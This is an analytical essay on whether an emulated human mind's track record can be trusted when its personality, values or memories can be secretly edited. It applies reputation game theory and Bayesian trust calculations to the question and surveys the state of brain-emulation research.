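# Judging an emulated mind by its track record when the mind can be edited

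## Emulated minds and the value of a track record

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would and for the same internal reasons. Most discussion concerns human brains, though nobody has emulated one. An emulated human would be a person, or something close to one, running as software. It would remember the original's childhood, share the original's skills and temper, and be able to hold a job, sign a contract or keep a secret.

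The obvious evidence for whether to rely on an emulated mind is its track record, meaning what others know of how it has behaved so far. Track records work well enough for biological humans because their characters mostly change slowly and nobody can rewrite them overnight. But someone with access to an emulation's files could alter its personality, values or memories without changing its name or record, so a true record might describe a mind that no longer exists.

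### Emulating, saving and copying a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches what a system does, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour to a chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A simulation's good behaviour in familiar situations is therefore weak evidence that it can be trusted in new ones, whereas an emulation's past conduct, like a human's, came from the same internal processes that will produce its next action.

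In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) describe the likeliest route to an emulation as starting with high-resolution microscopy of brain tissue. Software traces the cells and their connections, and researchers infer how each cell behaves, then tune the whole model and run it. The process destroys the tissue. Linssen and Koene propose to measure fidelity by how closely the emulation's behaviour matches the original person's across a wide range of skills, and they expect fidelity to come in grades, with better grades costing more. They also warn that tracing errors that drop connections between cells could erase or distort memories. So even before anyone edits the emulation, the biological person's track record is evidence about it only to the extent that the copy is faithful.

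Once the model runs, its condition at any instant is a very long list of numbers. Storing that list produces a saved state. Loading it restarts the mind from that moment, with no memory of anything that happened later, and loading it onto a second machine produces a second mind. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society full of cheap emulations, the economist Hanson (2016) expects each new copy to begin with exactly the same memories and habits and then diverge. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes, as measured by the emulation's own experience, since it might run much faster or slower than a human. Hanson also expects most of the work to be done by short-lived copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end, or retire, by the close of it.

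An operator who can save and load a mind can also load a slightly altered version of it. Here, an edit is a deliberate change to an emulation's personality, values or memories, whether made by the emulation or by someone else. Drift is the change that comes from ordinary experience and learning. Humans drift too, but their track records remain fairly reliable because drift is usually gradual and shows up in recent conduct.

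### The state of the field in late 2026

The fullest recent survey, by Zanichelli and colleagues, describes a small field that works mainly on small animals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their work requires a wiring map of the brain, recordings of the living brain's activity, and a model that fits both.

Mapping has gone furthest. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first map of the roundworm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, largely because AI now does much of the tracing. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The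 map has over 166,000 neurons, more than any earlier brain map. A human brain has 86 billion, about 500,000 times as many, and Januszewski and Jain write that modelling it "remains out of reach". The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single connections is a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

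Recording neurons' activity lags behind mapping their wiring. No team has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*. This matters because a wiring map does not determine how the cells behave, and nobody can yet reliably infer their behaviour from it.

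In March 2026 a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming and looking for food set off claims that scientists had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* rejected those claims, and Eon Systems, which made the video, acknowledged the model's gaps in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons, and the engineers chose by hand how a few of its output signals steer the body. Learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. This matters for judging character because a model that does not learn cannot form habits. No existing model can be used to test, even in miniature, whether conduct holds steady through saving, copying and editing. At the end of 2025 the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) still counted no validated working model of any brain, including those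 with only a few hundred neurons.

Some projects sound closer to human emulation than they are. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan, announced on 2 November 2026, to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Stanford team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging that it aims to collect from roughly 100 people over five years. The model may teach neuroscientists a good deal, but it will not be any one of those people, so it will not inherit anyone's track record.

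*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the 2025 survey, suggests that models of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives expert timelines of the mid-2040s at the earliest, assuming no artificial general intelligence comes first. Those timelines depend heavily on that assumption, since AI has already made brain mapping much cheaper.

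### The same name over a different mind

Suppose an emulated bookkeeper has kept a charity's accounts faultlessly for nine years, and a bank is deciding whether to give it control of a larger fund. The bank is the counterparty, meaning the person or body that must decide whether to rely on the mind. On Monday night somebody, perhaps a thief, the firm that runs the hardware, or the bookkeeper itself, edits the bookkeeper so that lying troubles it less. On Tuesday it has the same name and manner, it sincerely remembers nine honest years, and the charity gives it a glowing reference. All of this is accurate, but the bank can't learn from any of it that the bookkeeper was edited.

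Ordinary identity checks do not catch the edit, because nobody is impersonating the bookkeeper. Hanson expects emulations to be able to verify whom they are dealing with in most cases, and to want reliable records of their copy history, meaning which mind descends from which. A copy history would help the bank only if it also listed edits. Whether the edited bookkeeper is still the same person is a philosophical question, and Hanson leaves a version of it open, finding it unclear whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies grow apart. The bank can mostly do without an answer, because it needs to know whether the bookkeeper's conduct before the edit still predicts its conduct afterward.

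### Informing and disciplining

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) describes reputation as a link between past behaviour and expectations of future behaviour. This link has two functions, and either can fail without the other.

A track record can inform outsiders and discipline the person it describes. It informs because sellers, tradesmen and bookkeepers differ and know more about themselves than their customers do, so a record helps outsiders tell them apart. *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* illustrates this hidden information with Airbnb hosts who know that a flat has a defect and choose not to mention it. A record disciplines because somebody who would happily cut corners may refrain if a bad report would lose them future business. Discipline concerns hidden action, which is what the host does or fails to do when the guest cannot watch.

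Evidence from eBay shows both effects, discipline and sorting. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) compared sellers before and after the market suddenly became more transparent. Sellers with poor ratings beforehand tended to improve, which looks like discipline. But they were still rated worse than the others, which suggests lasting differences that a record can reveal. Klein and colleagues conclude that the greater transparency helped mainly by making sellers behave better, and less by sorting good sellers from bad. If that carries over to emulations, a counterparty who asks only whether the record describes the present mind overlooks much of what reputations do, and should also ask whether that mind still has something to lose by behaving badly.

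### Why a firm that could cheat behaves well

Mailath and Samuelson use the product-choice game to explain how a track record disciplines behaviour. A firm meets a new customer in each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a customised or standard product. In each cell below, the first number is the firm's payoff and the second is the customer's.

| | Customised product | Standard product |
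|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort earns the firm 3 instead of 2 if the customer buys the customised product, and 1 instead of 0 if the customer buys the standard one. A customer who expects low effort buys the standard product, and both sides get 1. With high effort and the customised product, the firm would get 2 and the customer 3. If *p* is the chance of high effort, the customised product is worth 3*p* to the customer and the standard one 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the customer would choose the customised product only if *p* were above one half.

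Repeating the game does not by itself make the record informative. When customers know exactly what kind of firm they face, the game after a hundred periods of high effort is the same as it was at the start, so the theory gives them no reason to expect high effort in the next period. Some equilibria sustain high effort because any lapse is punished, but others do not sustain it. Mailath and Samuelson therefore make customers uncertain about the firm's type, the lasting disposition behind its conduct, which they cannot see directly. The firm is most probably the ordinary kind, with the payoffs in the table, but there is a small chance that it is a committed kind, which always makes high effort.

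Even a very small chance that the firm is the committed kind is enough. Suppose customers put it at 1 in 100, and each can see how earlier customers fared. A customer buys the standard product only if they think the chance of high effort is at most a half. If the firm then makes high effort, the probability that it is the committed kind at least doubles, because the committed kind was certain to do so, while the overall chance was at most a half. Six doublings take 0.01 to 0.64, and from there every customer buys the customised product. An ordinary firm that imitates the committed one will therefore meet at most six customers who buy the standard product. At worst, it earns nothing from the first six customers and 2 from each one after that. For a firm that values next period at 99% of this one, that averages about 1.88 per period, against 1 for a firm that everybody expects to slack. Mailath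 and Samuelson trace the reasoning to work by Fudenberg and Levine in 1989.

After winning customers over, the firm could still earn 3 instead of 2 by making low effort for one period. But the committed kind of firm never makes low effort, so a single lapse shows customers that this firm isn't committed. If they buy the standard product from then on, the firm loses one unit in every later period. The lapse is therefore profitable only for a firm that cares less about all later periods combined than about the current one.

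An emulation could fit this story well, as long as neither its type nor its patience changes unseen. An edit might leave a mind's views on honesty untouched but make it care less about next year. By the arithmetic above, that could be enough to turn a careful imitator into a cheat. Short-lived copies raise a related worry. A copy that will end this afternoon has no later customers of its own, so its good behaviour would have to come from concern for the other copies who share its name. Hanson's forecast gives some ground for hope, because most wages in it go to about a thousand families of copies, each sharing a single name, and a scandal would hurt every copy with that name.

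### What ten kept promises are worth when nobody can edit

The informing job allows a cleaner calculation. Suppose a mind that nobody can edit is either reliable, meaning it keeps every promise, or unreliable, meaning it keeps each promise with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The trust level is the probability the counterparty assigns to the mind being reliable, and it starts at 0.5.

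Bayes' rule gives the trust level after a run of kept promises: the chance of seeing that run from a reliable mind, as a share of the chance of seeing it at all. A reliable mind produces *n* kept promises in a row for certain. An unreliable one does so with probability 0.8 multiplied by itself *n* times. With equal starting odds,

trust level after *n* kept promises = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + 0.8ⁿ).

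For ten promises, 0.8ⁿ is about 0.107, and the trust level is 1/1.107, or about 0.90. For twenty, 0.8ⁿ is about 0.0115, and the trust level is about 0.99. The last column below gives the chance that the mind keeps its next promise, taking into account that even the unreliable type usually does.

| Promises kept in a row | Trust level | Chance of keeping the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
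| 1 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.998 |

The last column is the one to use when making a decision. Suppose a deal gains the counterparty 5 if the mind keeps its word and loses them 100 if it doesn't. With no record, the deal loses 5.5 on average. After five kept promises it still loses slightly, after six it makes a small profit, and after ten it is worth about 3. The record is valuable to this counterparty because it turns a deal they should refuse into one worth taking. If a broken promise lost them only 10, the deal would have been worth taking without a record, and the record would have mattered much less.

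The starting level of trust matters much less than the 80% figure. A sceptic who begins at 0.1 needs about ten extra kept promises to catch up with someone who began at 0.5. But if unreliable minds keep 95% of their promises, ten kept promises lift trust only to about 0.63, and it takes 43 to reach 0.90. If an unreliable mind keeps every small promise while waiting for a large one, a record of small promises is no evidence of reliability, however long it runs. The two jobs conflict here, because the better the discipline works, the more unreliable minds behave like reliable ones and the less anyone learns from watching them. This may not matter to the counterparty while the discipline lasts, but it should matter when the counterparty is about to offer enough to make breaking a promise worth the lost reputation.

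In the model, a single broken promise proves the mind unreliable and sends trust to zero. It is more realistic to assume that the reliable type keeps 99% of its promises. Then ten kept promises followed by one broken one leave trust at about 0.30, well below where it started, and the mind must keep about fourteen more promises to regain the trust it had before the lapse. Reputation disciplines behavior partly because trust builds slowly and falls fast.

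### How much editing would be possible

All of these figures apply only if the mind being judged is the mind that made the record. How far that holds for emulations depends on how well people can edit them. Hanson assumes people will not be able to edit them very well, arguing that because brains are complex and poorly understood, emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks".

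Hanson explains the reasoning most clearly in Scientific American's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, where he compares brains to old software. A programmer can write an emulator that lets a new computer run an old program without knowing how the program works. To do the same for a brain, engineers would need cheap computers, good enough scans, and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals, but they would not need to know which circuits make somebody keep a promise. On this view, people could run emulated minds long before they knew how to redesign them.

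If Hanson is right, the bank in the earlier example has a manageable problem. The most dangerous edit for the bank would change whether the bookkeeper keeps its word but leave its skill, memory and manner intact. Few edits would be that precise, and researchers could study the known ones to learn how each affects conduct. Cruder edits would tend to leave the mind visibly confused or bad at its job, which a counterparty could notice without special tools.

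The assumption that only limited tweaks are possible may not hold for long, and it may protect less than it seems to. The book's wage forecast supposes 1,000 useful tweaks, which is not a small number. An owner might find it very useful to make a scrupulous worker more pliable, and a single tweak of that sort would be enough to undermine the worker's track record. Saved states also make trial and error easy. Someone could copy a mind, change something almost at random, test the result, discard it and try again thousands of times. Dog breeders changed the temperament of dogs without knowing any neuroscience, even though they had to wait for each new litter to see the results.

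Building emulations might supply some of the missing understanding. Zanichelli and colleagues find that passive recordings often don't provide enough data to determine a model, and they call for experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and track the effects. Such experiments also teach people what the parts of a brain do. Knowing what makes a person honest would take much more than that, so the assumption seems reasonable for the first emulations, but it seems weaker once emulations have existed for twenty years.

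A counterparty can therefore roughly accept the figure of 0.90 after ten kept promises only if precise edits are rare or it would hear of them. If such edits are easy to make and a reliable mind can become unreliable without anyone noticing, the right figure is lower than 0.90.

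## Discounting a record for edits nobody sees

Ten kept promises earned a trust of 0.90, and how far hidden edits should lower it depends on how often they happen. Suppose that after each promise there is a chance *e*, the hidden edit rate, that somebody edits a reliable mind into an unreliable one and nobody else notices. This rate depends on who can edit the mind and why they would, and inspection might lower it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that nobody ever edits an unreliable mind back into a reliable one.

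### The trust ceiling

The rest of the earlier example still holds, with *q* standing for the chance that an unreliable mind keeps any one promise. Each time the mind keeps a promise, the counterparty makes two adjustments. Bayes' rule raises trust from *p* to *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). The counterparty then multiplies the result by 1 − *e*, because somebody may have edited the mind since it kept the promise:

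new trust = (1 − *e*) × *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The first adjustment pushes trust up and the second pulls it down. They cancel out when the new trust level equals the old one. Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by *p* leaves *p* + (1 − *p*)*q* = 1 − *e*, so

trust ceiling = 1 − *e* / (1 − *q*).

With *q* at 0.8, the ceiling on trust is 0.9 for a hidden edit rate of 0.02 and 0.5 for a rate of 0.1. Kept promises can't raise trust above the ceiling, however many there are. If a counterparty starts out with more trust than that, their trust will fall to the ceiling even if the mind keeps every promise.

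The last column below shows the average value, at the ceiling, of the earlier deal, which could gain 5 or lose 100.

| Hidden edit rate | Trust after 10 kept promises | Trust after 20 | Trust ceiling | Value of the deal at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 3.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 2.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
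| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −5.50 |

In the bottom row, a mind with a thousand kept promises is worth exactly as much to the counterparty as a stranger.

The chance that the mind keeps its next promise is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, which equals 1 − *e* at the ceiling. So after a long flawless record, the chance that it breaks its next promise is the hidden edit rate, *e*. The deal is worth taking if that rate is below the possible gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which here is 5/105, or a little under 5%. As long as the ceiling is above zero, the counterparty can apply this test without knowing *q*, which would be hard to estimate.

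Hidden edits also make old evidence less useful. At a rate of 0.02, a sceptic who began at 0.1 reaches 0.88 after thirty kept promises, while someone who began at 0.9 is still at 0.90, so their starting beliefs hardly matter by then. The bank in the earlier example should therefore give little weight to most of the bookkeeper's nine honest years and look closely at the last few dozen promises.

The ceiling falls as unreliable minds keep more of their promises. At an edit rate of 0.02, the ceiling is 0.6 if they keep 95% of their promises. It drops to zero if they keep 98%, because edits then arrive as fast as broken promises can expose them.

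### When small deals reveal nothing

If an edited mind keeps every small promise while it waits for something worth stealing, *q* is 1 and, as before, kept promises do not raise trust. The adjustment for edits still applies, so at an edit rate of 0.02, trust falls by 2% each period and halves in about 34 periods, even though the mind's conduct is perfect.

Suppose further that the edited mind would certainly break its word on the large deal. The counterparty should then take that deal only if their trust is above 100/105, or about 95.2%. If they begin 99% sure of the mind, they will be 97% sure after one period and 95.1% sure after two, which is too low. If a broken promise would lose them only 10 instead of 100, they could keep taking the deal for nineteen periods before their trust fell too far. If they can't reduce the loss, they need evidence that small deals cannot provide.

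So far a period has meant the time from one promise to the next. A counterparty who measures the edit rate per month instead needs to know whether those months are subjective or calendar months. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed lives through about 19 subjective years in one calendar week. Suppose the hidden edit rate is 0.02 per month and no new evidence arrives. If the months are subjective, perhaps because the mind regularly thinks about altering itself, the week contains about 230 of them, and trust that stood at 0.9 on Monday falls below 0.01 by the following Monday. If they are calendar months, perhaps because only a human technician can make the edits, trust falls by less than half a percentage point over the same week.

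A faster mind also produces evidence faster. A mind that keeps one promise per subjective day would keep 7,000 in that week, and if unreliable minds occasionally break such promises, the ceiling would be above 0.99 on either clock. A fast mind could therefore be quite easy to assess for someone who is watching it, but a counterparty who last looked a week ago is relying on evidence that is 19 subjective years old.

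### When the unreliable type picks its moment

A fixed *q* models misbehaviour as an accident. Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, instead models an unreliable government that chooses when to misbehave. In each period, households decide whether to produce goods, and the government then either collects a set tax or confiscates everything. Households gain from producing if the government only taxes and lose money if it confiscates. A trustworthy government can only tax, while an opportunistic one does whatever benefits it most over time. At the start of each period, unseen by households, a trustworthy government turns opportunistic with a small probability *e*, and an opportunistic one turns trustworthy with a small probability *g*.

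If the government confiscates, households know that it was opportunistic, so trust drops to *g*, the chance that it has turned trustworthy since. If it only taxes, they use Bayes' rule. Writing *s* for the chance that an opportunistic government confiscates, they raise trust from *p* to

*r* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)),

and then allow for unseen change in both directions:

new trust = (1 − *e*)*r* + *g*(1 − *r*).

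This is the same rule as before, with 1 − *s* in place of *q* and an extra term for governments that reform. The highest trust it can produce is 1 − *e*. Trust reaches that level when households were sure that an opportunistic government would confiscate, but the government only taxed.

Phelan finds exactly one equilibrium in which everybody's behaviour depends only on the current trust level. For some number of periods after a confiscation, an opportunistic government randomises between taxing and confiscating, with odds that leave households indifferent about producing. Each period without a confiscation raises trust, and more households produce. Once trust is high enough for all of them to produce, an opportunistic government is certain to confiscate. Betrayal therefore looks erratic to households, and trust returns slowly. Governments that have betrayed recently are more likely to do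 it again.

The argument rules out two simpler patterns, in which opportunistic governments always confiscate or never do. If they always confiscated, households would produce almost nothing just after a betrayal. A government would then have almost nothing to take and could earn an excellent reputation by holding off for a single period, so it would hold off. If opportunistic governments never confiscated, households would have no reason to fear a government they knew to be opportunistic. It could then confiscate without losing their trust, so it would confiscate.

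If the government's type were permanent, a single confiscation would reveal it forever, as a single lapse does for the firm in the product-choice game, so a patient opportunist would never confiscate. But if there is any chance of unseen change, households can regain some trust after a betrayal. The punishment is then temporary, and the government again has a reason to behave well. That is why Phelan gets erratic betrayal from any positive rate of change.

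Mailath and Samuelson adapt this to the product-choice game. Suppose there is a 2% chance each period that a new firm secretly takes over the old one's name, and half of new firms are committed. After a period of low effort, customers put the chance of facing a committed firm at 0.01. Successive periods of high effort raise that estimate to 0.03, 0.07, 0.14, 0.29 and then 0.58. Until it reaches 0.58, customers face an even chance of low effort in every period. At 0.58 they all buy the customised product, and an ordinary firm slacks for certain. The chance of low effort is slightly lower, at 42%, but every customer is exposed to it. If the firm makes high effort even then, the estimate jumps to 0.99. With a takeover chance of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 50, the estimate takes twelve periods instead of five to rise high enough for all customers to buy the customised product, because after a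 lapse they have less reason to think a new firm has taken over.

An emulation may therefore be riskiest when its record first becomes good enough for someone to entrust it with everything. Phelan's pattern isn't inevitable, though, because the same model has other equilibria, in which behaviour depends on more of the past than the current trust level reflects. In some of them, an opportunistic government keeps behaving well after it has regained full trust.

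### When rare change does little harm

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, also study a long-lived player whom a successor may replace unseen, but they reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They calculate the least this player can earn in any equilibrium, both at the start and after any history that could arise. If replacement is rare and the player is patient enough, both amounts are close to what it would earn if it could publicly commit to its best course of action. In the product-choice game, that is 2 per period.

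Their result, like Phelan's, depends on customers never being able to rule out the committed type completely. Suppose a new firm takes over in 1 period in 1,000, and 1 in 100 of these firms is committed. However badly the present firm has behaved, customers must put the probability that it is now committed at 1 in 100,000 or more. As before, this probability at least doubles each time a doubtful customer sees high effort, so about sixteen doublings raise it above one half. A firm that starts imitating the committed type today will therefore meet at most about sixteen doubtful customers. If it values next period at 99% of this one, it can count on an average payoff of about 1.7 per period, and at 99.99%, about 1.99.

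Rarer replacement doesn't always help. If new firms take over once in a million periods, a firm with a ruined name has to start from 1 in 100 million. It then needs about 26 doublings, but the firm that values the next period 99% as much as the current one can count on only about 1.5. Replacement therefore has to be rare, but the firm also has to be patient enough to wait out a recovery that gets longer as replacement gets rarer.

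Mailath and Samuelson explain how the two results fit together. Their version of Phelan's model is a special case of the setting that Ekmekci and colleagues study, but Phelan keeps the replacement rate fixed as the firm becomes more patient, while Ekmekci and colleagues let it shrink towards zero. A fixed rate gives customers new reason for doubt in every period, and the chance of being replaced limits how much the firm cares about the future. If the rate shrinks and the firm is patient enough, those doubts and the cost of overcoming them become small compared with what the firm stands to earn.

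The two results also measure different things, and the difference matters more to a counterparty than the limits do. Ekmekci and colleagues show that the owner of the reputation does well. A firm earns about 2 if customers nearly always buy the customised product, which they will do as long as high effort is somewhat more likely than not. So the result guarantees that people will generally trust a patient mind, but not that the mind will seldom let them down.

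Ekmekci and colleagues note that their conditions hold when the game is played very frequently. That could favour fast emulations. If a mind closes a thousand deals a day and edits depend on human technicians, an edit between one deal and the next is very unlikely, and the next deal comes so soon that the mind hardly discounts it.

*Reputation and Impermanent Types* (Wiseman, 2006) models a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one market after another. A tough store always fights competitors who enter, a weak one would prefer to let them in, and the store's type can change between markets. If the type's persistence is below some minimum, the store cannot sustain any reputation for toughness. Similarly, the trust ceiling reaches zero once edits become frequent enough. Above the minimum, periods in which competitors stay out alternate with periods in which they enter. With infinitely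 many markets, there is also an equilibrium in which the store, however patient, earns clearly less than if it could commit to fighting. Wiseman interprets this to mean that a reputation "must be renewed occasionally".

Ekmekci and colleagues' guarantee therefore does not hold in every setting. To judge whether it applies, a counterparty would need to know roughly how often the mind deals, how often hidden edits happen, and how much the mind cares about the future. An edit could change how much it cares about the future as easily as it could change its honesty.

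### Why a fixed character can make a record worse

Even a mind that nobody could ever edit would cause trouble when outsiders see its conduct imperfectly, as they nearly always do. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that if a long-lived player's type is permanent and the public sees only a noisy signal of its actions, a strategic player cannot forever keep up a reputation for behaviour it would not choose in a one-off game. In the long run, others almost certainly learn its true type.

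The problem arises once a reputation is well established. Observers who are nearly certain about somebody hardly change their opinion after one bad outcome, because they put it down to bad luck. A small lapse then does almost no damage to a strategic player's reputation, so the player will sometimes risk one. Each lapse reveals very little, but a long series of them eventually exposes the player.

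The promise example shows the size of this effect. Suppose reliable minds keep 99% of their promises and unreliable ones keep 80%. If nobody can edit the mind and it has kept a hundred promises in a row, one broken promise leaves trust above 0.9999999, and the mind could break seven in a row before trust fell below one half. With a hidden edit rate of 0.02, a long flawless record brings trust to only about 0.90, and a single broken promise lowers it to 0.29. The counterparty no longer assumes that the broken promise was a lapse, because somebody may have edited the mind.

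A little hidden change can therefore keep a record worth watching and give the mind a reason to keep behaving well. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs uncertainty about types to be "continually replenished". Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a disappointing meal at a restaurant that has always been good. If restaurants never changed, a regular would dismiss the meal, but a regular who thinks the chef may have left will take it seriously. The restaurant therefore has to keep serving good meals to show that the chef is still there.

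This is hardly a reason to welcome hidden edits, since they bring real betrayals as well as vigilance. Other arrangements can have a similar effect. Besides changing types, *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists competition among several long-lived players, and short memories among those who deal with them, as mechanisms that can sustain a reputation in the long run. A counterparty could imitate a short memory by looking only at the mind's last few dozen promises, even if they believed nobody could edit it.

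### When change is a choice

In the models so far, nobody controls how the mind changes. But an emulation or its owner could spend money on security, turn down lucrative edits, or become careless. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2010), in *Reputation for Quality*, model a firm that decides how much to invest in the quality of its product. Quality is either high or low and stays the same until a shock arrives, when the firm's current investment determines the chance that quality will be high from then on. Customers see neither investment nor quality, and the firm's reputation is their belief that quality is high.

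For an emulation, quality would correspond to being the reliable type, and shocks to the occasions when its character could be changed, such as a move to new hardware or an offer to make it more agreeable. The firm invests when the rate of shocks, multiplied by the firm's gain from having high rather than low quality, exceeds the cost of investing. High quality is valuable only for its effect on the firm's future reputation, so the result depends on how customers learn about quality.

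Suppose customers learn about a firm's quality through breakthroughs, which only a high-quality firm can produce. A breakthrough raises the firm's reputation to the maximum, so the firm gains a lot from one when its reputation is low and very little when it is already high. Firms therefore invest when their reputation is low and stop when it is high. After each breakthrough, the firm stops investing, and its reputation falls until the firm invests again or has another breakthrough.

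Now suppose customers learn through breakdowns that only a low-quality firm can suffer. A breakdown destroys the firm's reputation, so firms with good reputations have the most to lose and keep investing in quality, while firms with bad ones give up. The reputation at which a firm gives up depends partly on what customers expect. If they assume it has stopped investing, it has less reason to invest, and it can get stuck with a bad reputation.

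A bookkeeper's reputation depends mostly on failures, because people hear about missing money but nobody announces that this month's accounts were honest. If the model carries over, an emulated bookkeeper with an excellent reputation will work hard to protect its character from edits, and one already caught stealing will not bother. A counterparty should then be wary of offering the disgraced bookkeeper an easy second chance. There is some evidence for this pattern among humans. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a 2009 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that eBay sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and more likely to leave. If people instead judge an emulated scientist by its occasional discoveries, a counterparty should be most wary just after a major discovery.

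Most news is less clear-cut than this, since honest bookkeepers sometimes lose money and mediocre scientists sometimes get lucky. For a class of imperfect signals and low investment costs, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's 2013 version has an equilibrium in which firms invest until their reputation is high and then stop. They stop for the reason Cripps and colleagues identified, which is that a firm gains little from further effort once customers are nearly certain about it.

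Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also find that as shocks become very frequent, investment disappears if customers learn through breakthroughs, but a firm with a good reputation may still invest if they learn through breakdowns. So if emulations become easy to edit, reputation may remain a protection for longer in jobs where failures are conspicuous than in jobs where successes are.

### Expecting too much of a reliable mind

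All of these calculations rely on the counterparty knowing how a reliable mind behaves. Counterparties have long experience with human bookkeepers, but nobody has any with emulations. Even a small mistake about how a reliable emulation behaves can do a surprising amount of damage.

Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, returns to the firm that chooses high or low effort, with customers who see only a noisy signal of quality. Suppose high effort leads to a good signal 90% of the time and low effort 70% of the time, but customers slightly overestimate the committed firm and expect a good signal from it 90.1% of the time. The firm then loses the whole benefit of reputation. However patient it is, it can earn no more than it could if everybody knew it was not committed, which with these numbers is at most 1.5 per period. With correct expectations, it could earn nearly 2.

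The benefit disappears because no firm can produce the evidence customers look for. In the promise example, suppose a truly reliable mind keeps only 99% of its promises, because accidents happen, but counterparties believe it would keep 99.9%. An ordinary mind can also keep 99% by trying its best. A record of ten broken promises in 1,000 is then over a million times more likely from such an ordinary mind than from the reliable mind counterparties imagine. They therefore become convinced that the mind isn't committed, even if it is. An ordinary mind then has much less reason to make a perfect effort, because doing so no longer earns a reputation for commitment.

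The opposite mistake does much less harm. If customers expect the committed firm to produce a good signal 89.9% of the time, the firm can match that by nearly always making high effort, and reputation works almost as before. Vong shows that, in general, reputation survives if some pattern of behaviour by the firm could produce the signals customers associate with commitment, and otherwise collapses.

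A counterparty would therefore do better to set the standard for a reliable emulation slightly too low than slightly too high. It would be risky for a contract to assume, as a textbook example might, that such a mind never breaks a promise. But leniency is not always enough. In another of Vong's examples, some customer reports are inconclusive, and the firm's behavior doesn't affect how often this happens. If customers believe that a committed firm would generate slightly fewer inconclusive reports, reputation collapses again, even though they are right about how often it generates good ones. An emulation's counterparties could make the same mistake about how often audits come back unclear, or how often an honest mind contradicts itself.

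Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, find a related weakness when observers are merely unsure how conduct affects what they see. They construct examples with equilibria in which a long-lived player earns substantially less than commitment would bring, even though it might be a committed type. The first counterparties of emulations will probably face the same uncertainty, since nobody will yet know how often a faithful, unedited mind misses a deadline.

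## Sorting edits by how much they change conduct

The hidden edit rate counts only edits that turn a reliable mind into an unreliable one, and many edits would not do that. A counterparty who hears about an edit has to work out which parts of the record it makes a poor guide to future conduct. If the charity tells the bank that it has made its bookkeeper a faster typist, the bank has little reason to disregard nine honest years, but it should worry if the edit made the bookkeeper bolder with money.

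### What each kind of edit makes irrelevant

Past conduct predicts future conduct as long as its cause is still in place. An edit that changes the cause of some conduct makes that conduct irrelevant as evidence, but the rest of the record may still be predictive. The table applies this to four kinds of edit. Memory edits are hard to classify this way because they change what a mind knows about its own past.

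| Edit to | Example | Conduct that stops being a good guide | Conduct that probably remains one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Faster typing | Speed, error rates, deadlines met | Honesty, discretion, patience |
| Mood | Lifting a long depression | Energy and caution during the depression | Skill, and conduct in earlier good spells |
| Personality trait | More impulsiveness | Patience, prudence, temptations resisted | Skill, and conduct that took no self-restraint |
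| Value | Less dislike of lying | Honesty when nobody could check | Skill, and honesty when a lie would have come out |

Skill edits are the easiest to accept, but they can weaken the evidence that comes afterward. A bookkeeper who becomes much better at accounting also becomes better at hiding a theft. The nine honest years before the edit still count, because someone would probably have noticed a theft then, but clean months after the edit are weaker evidence. In the earlier formula, the edit raises *q*, the chance that an unreliable mind appears to keep a promise, and so lowers the trust ceiling.

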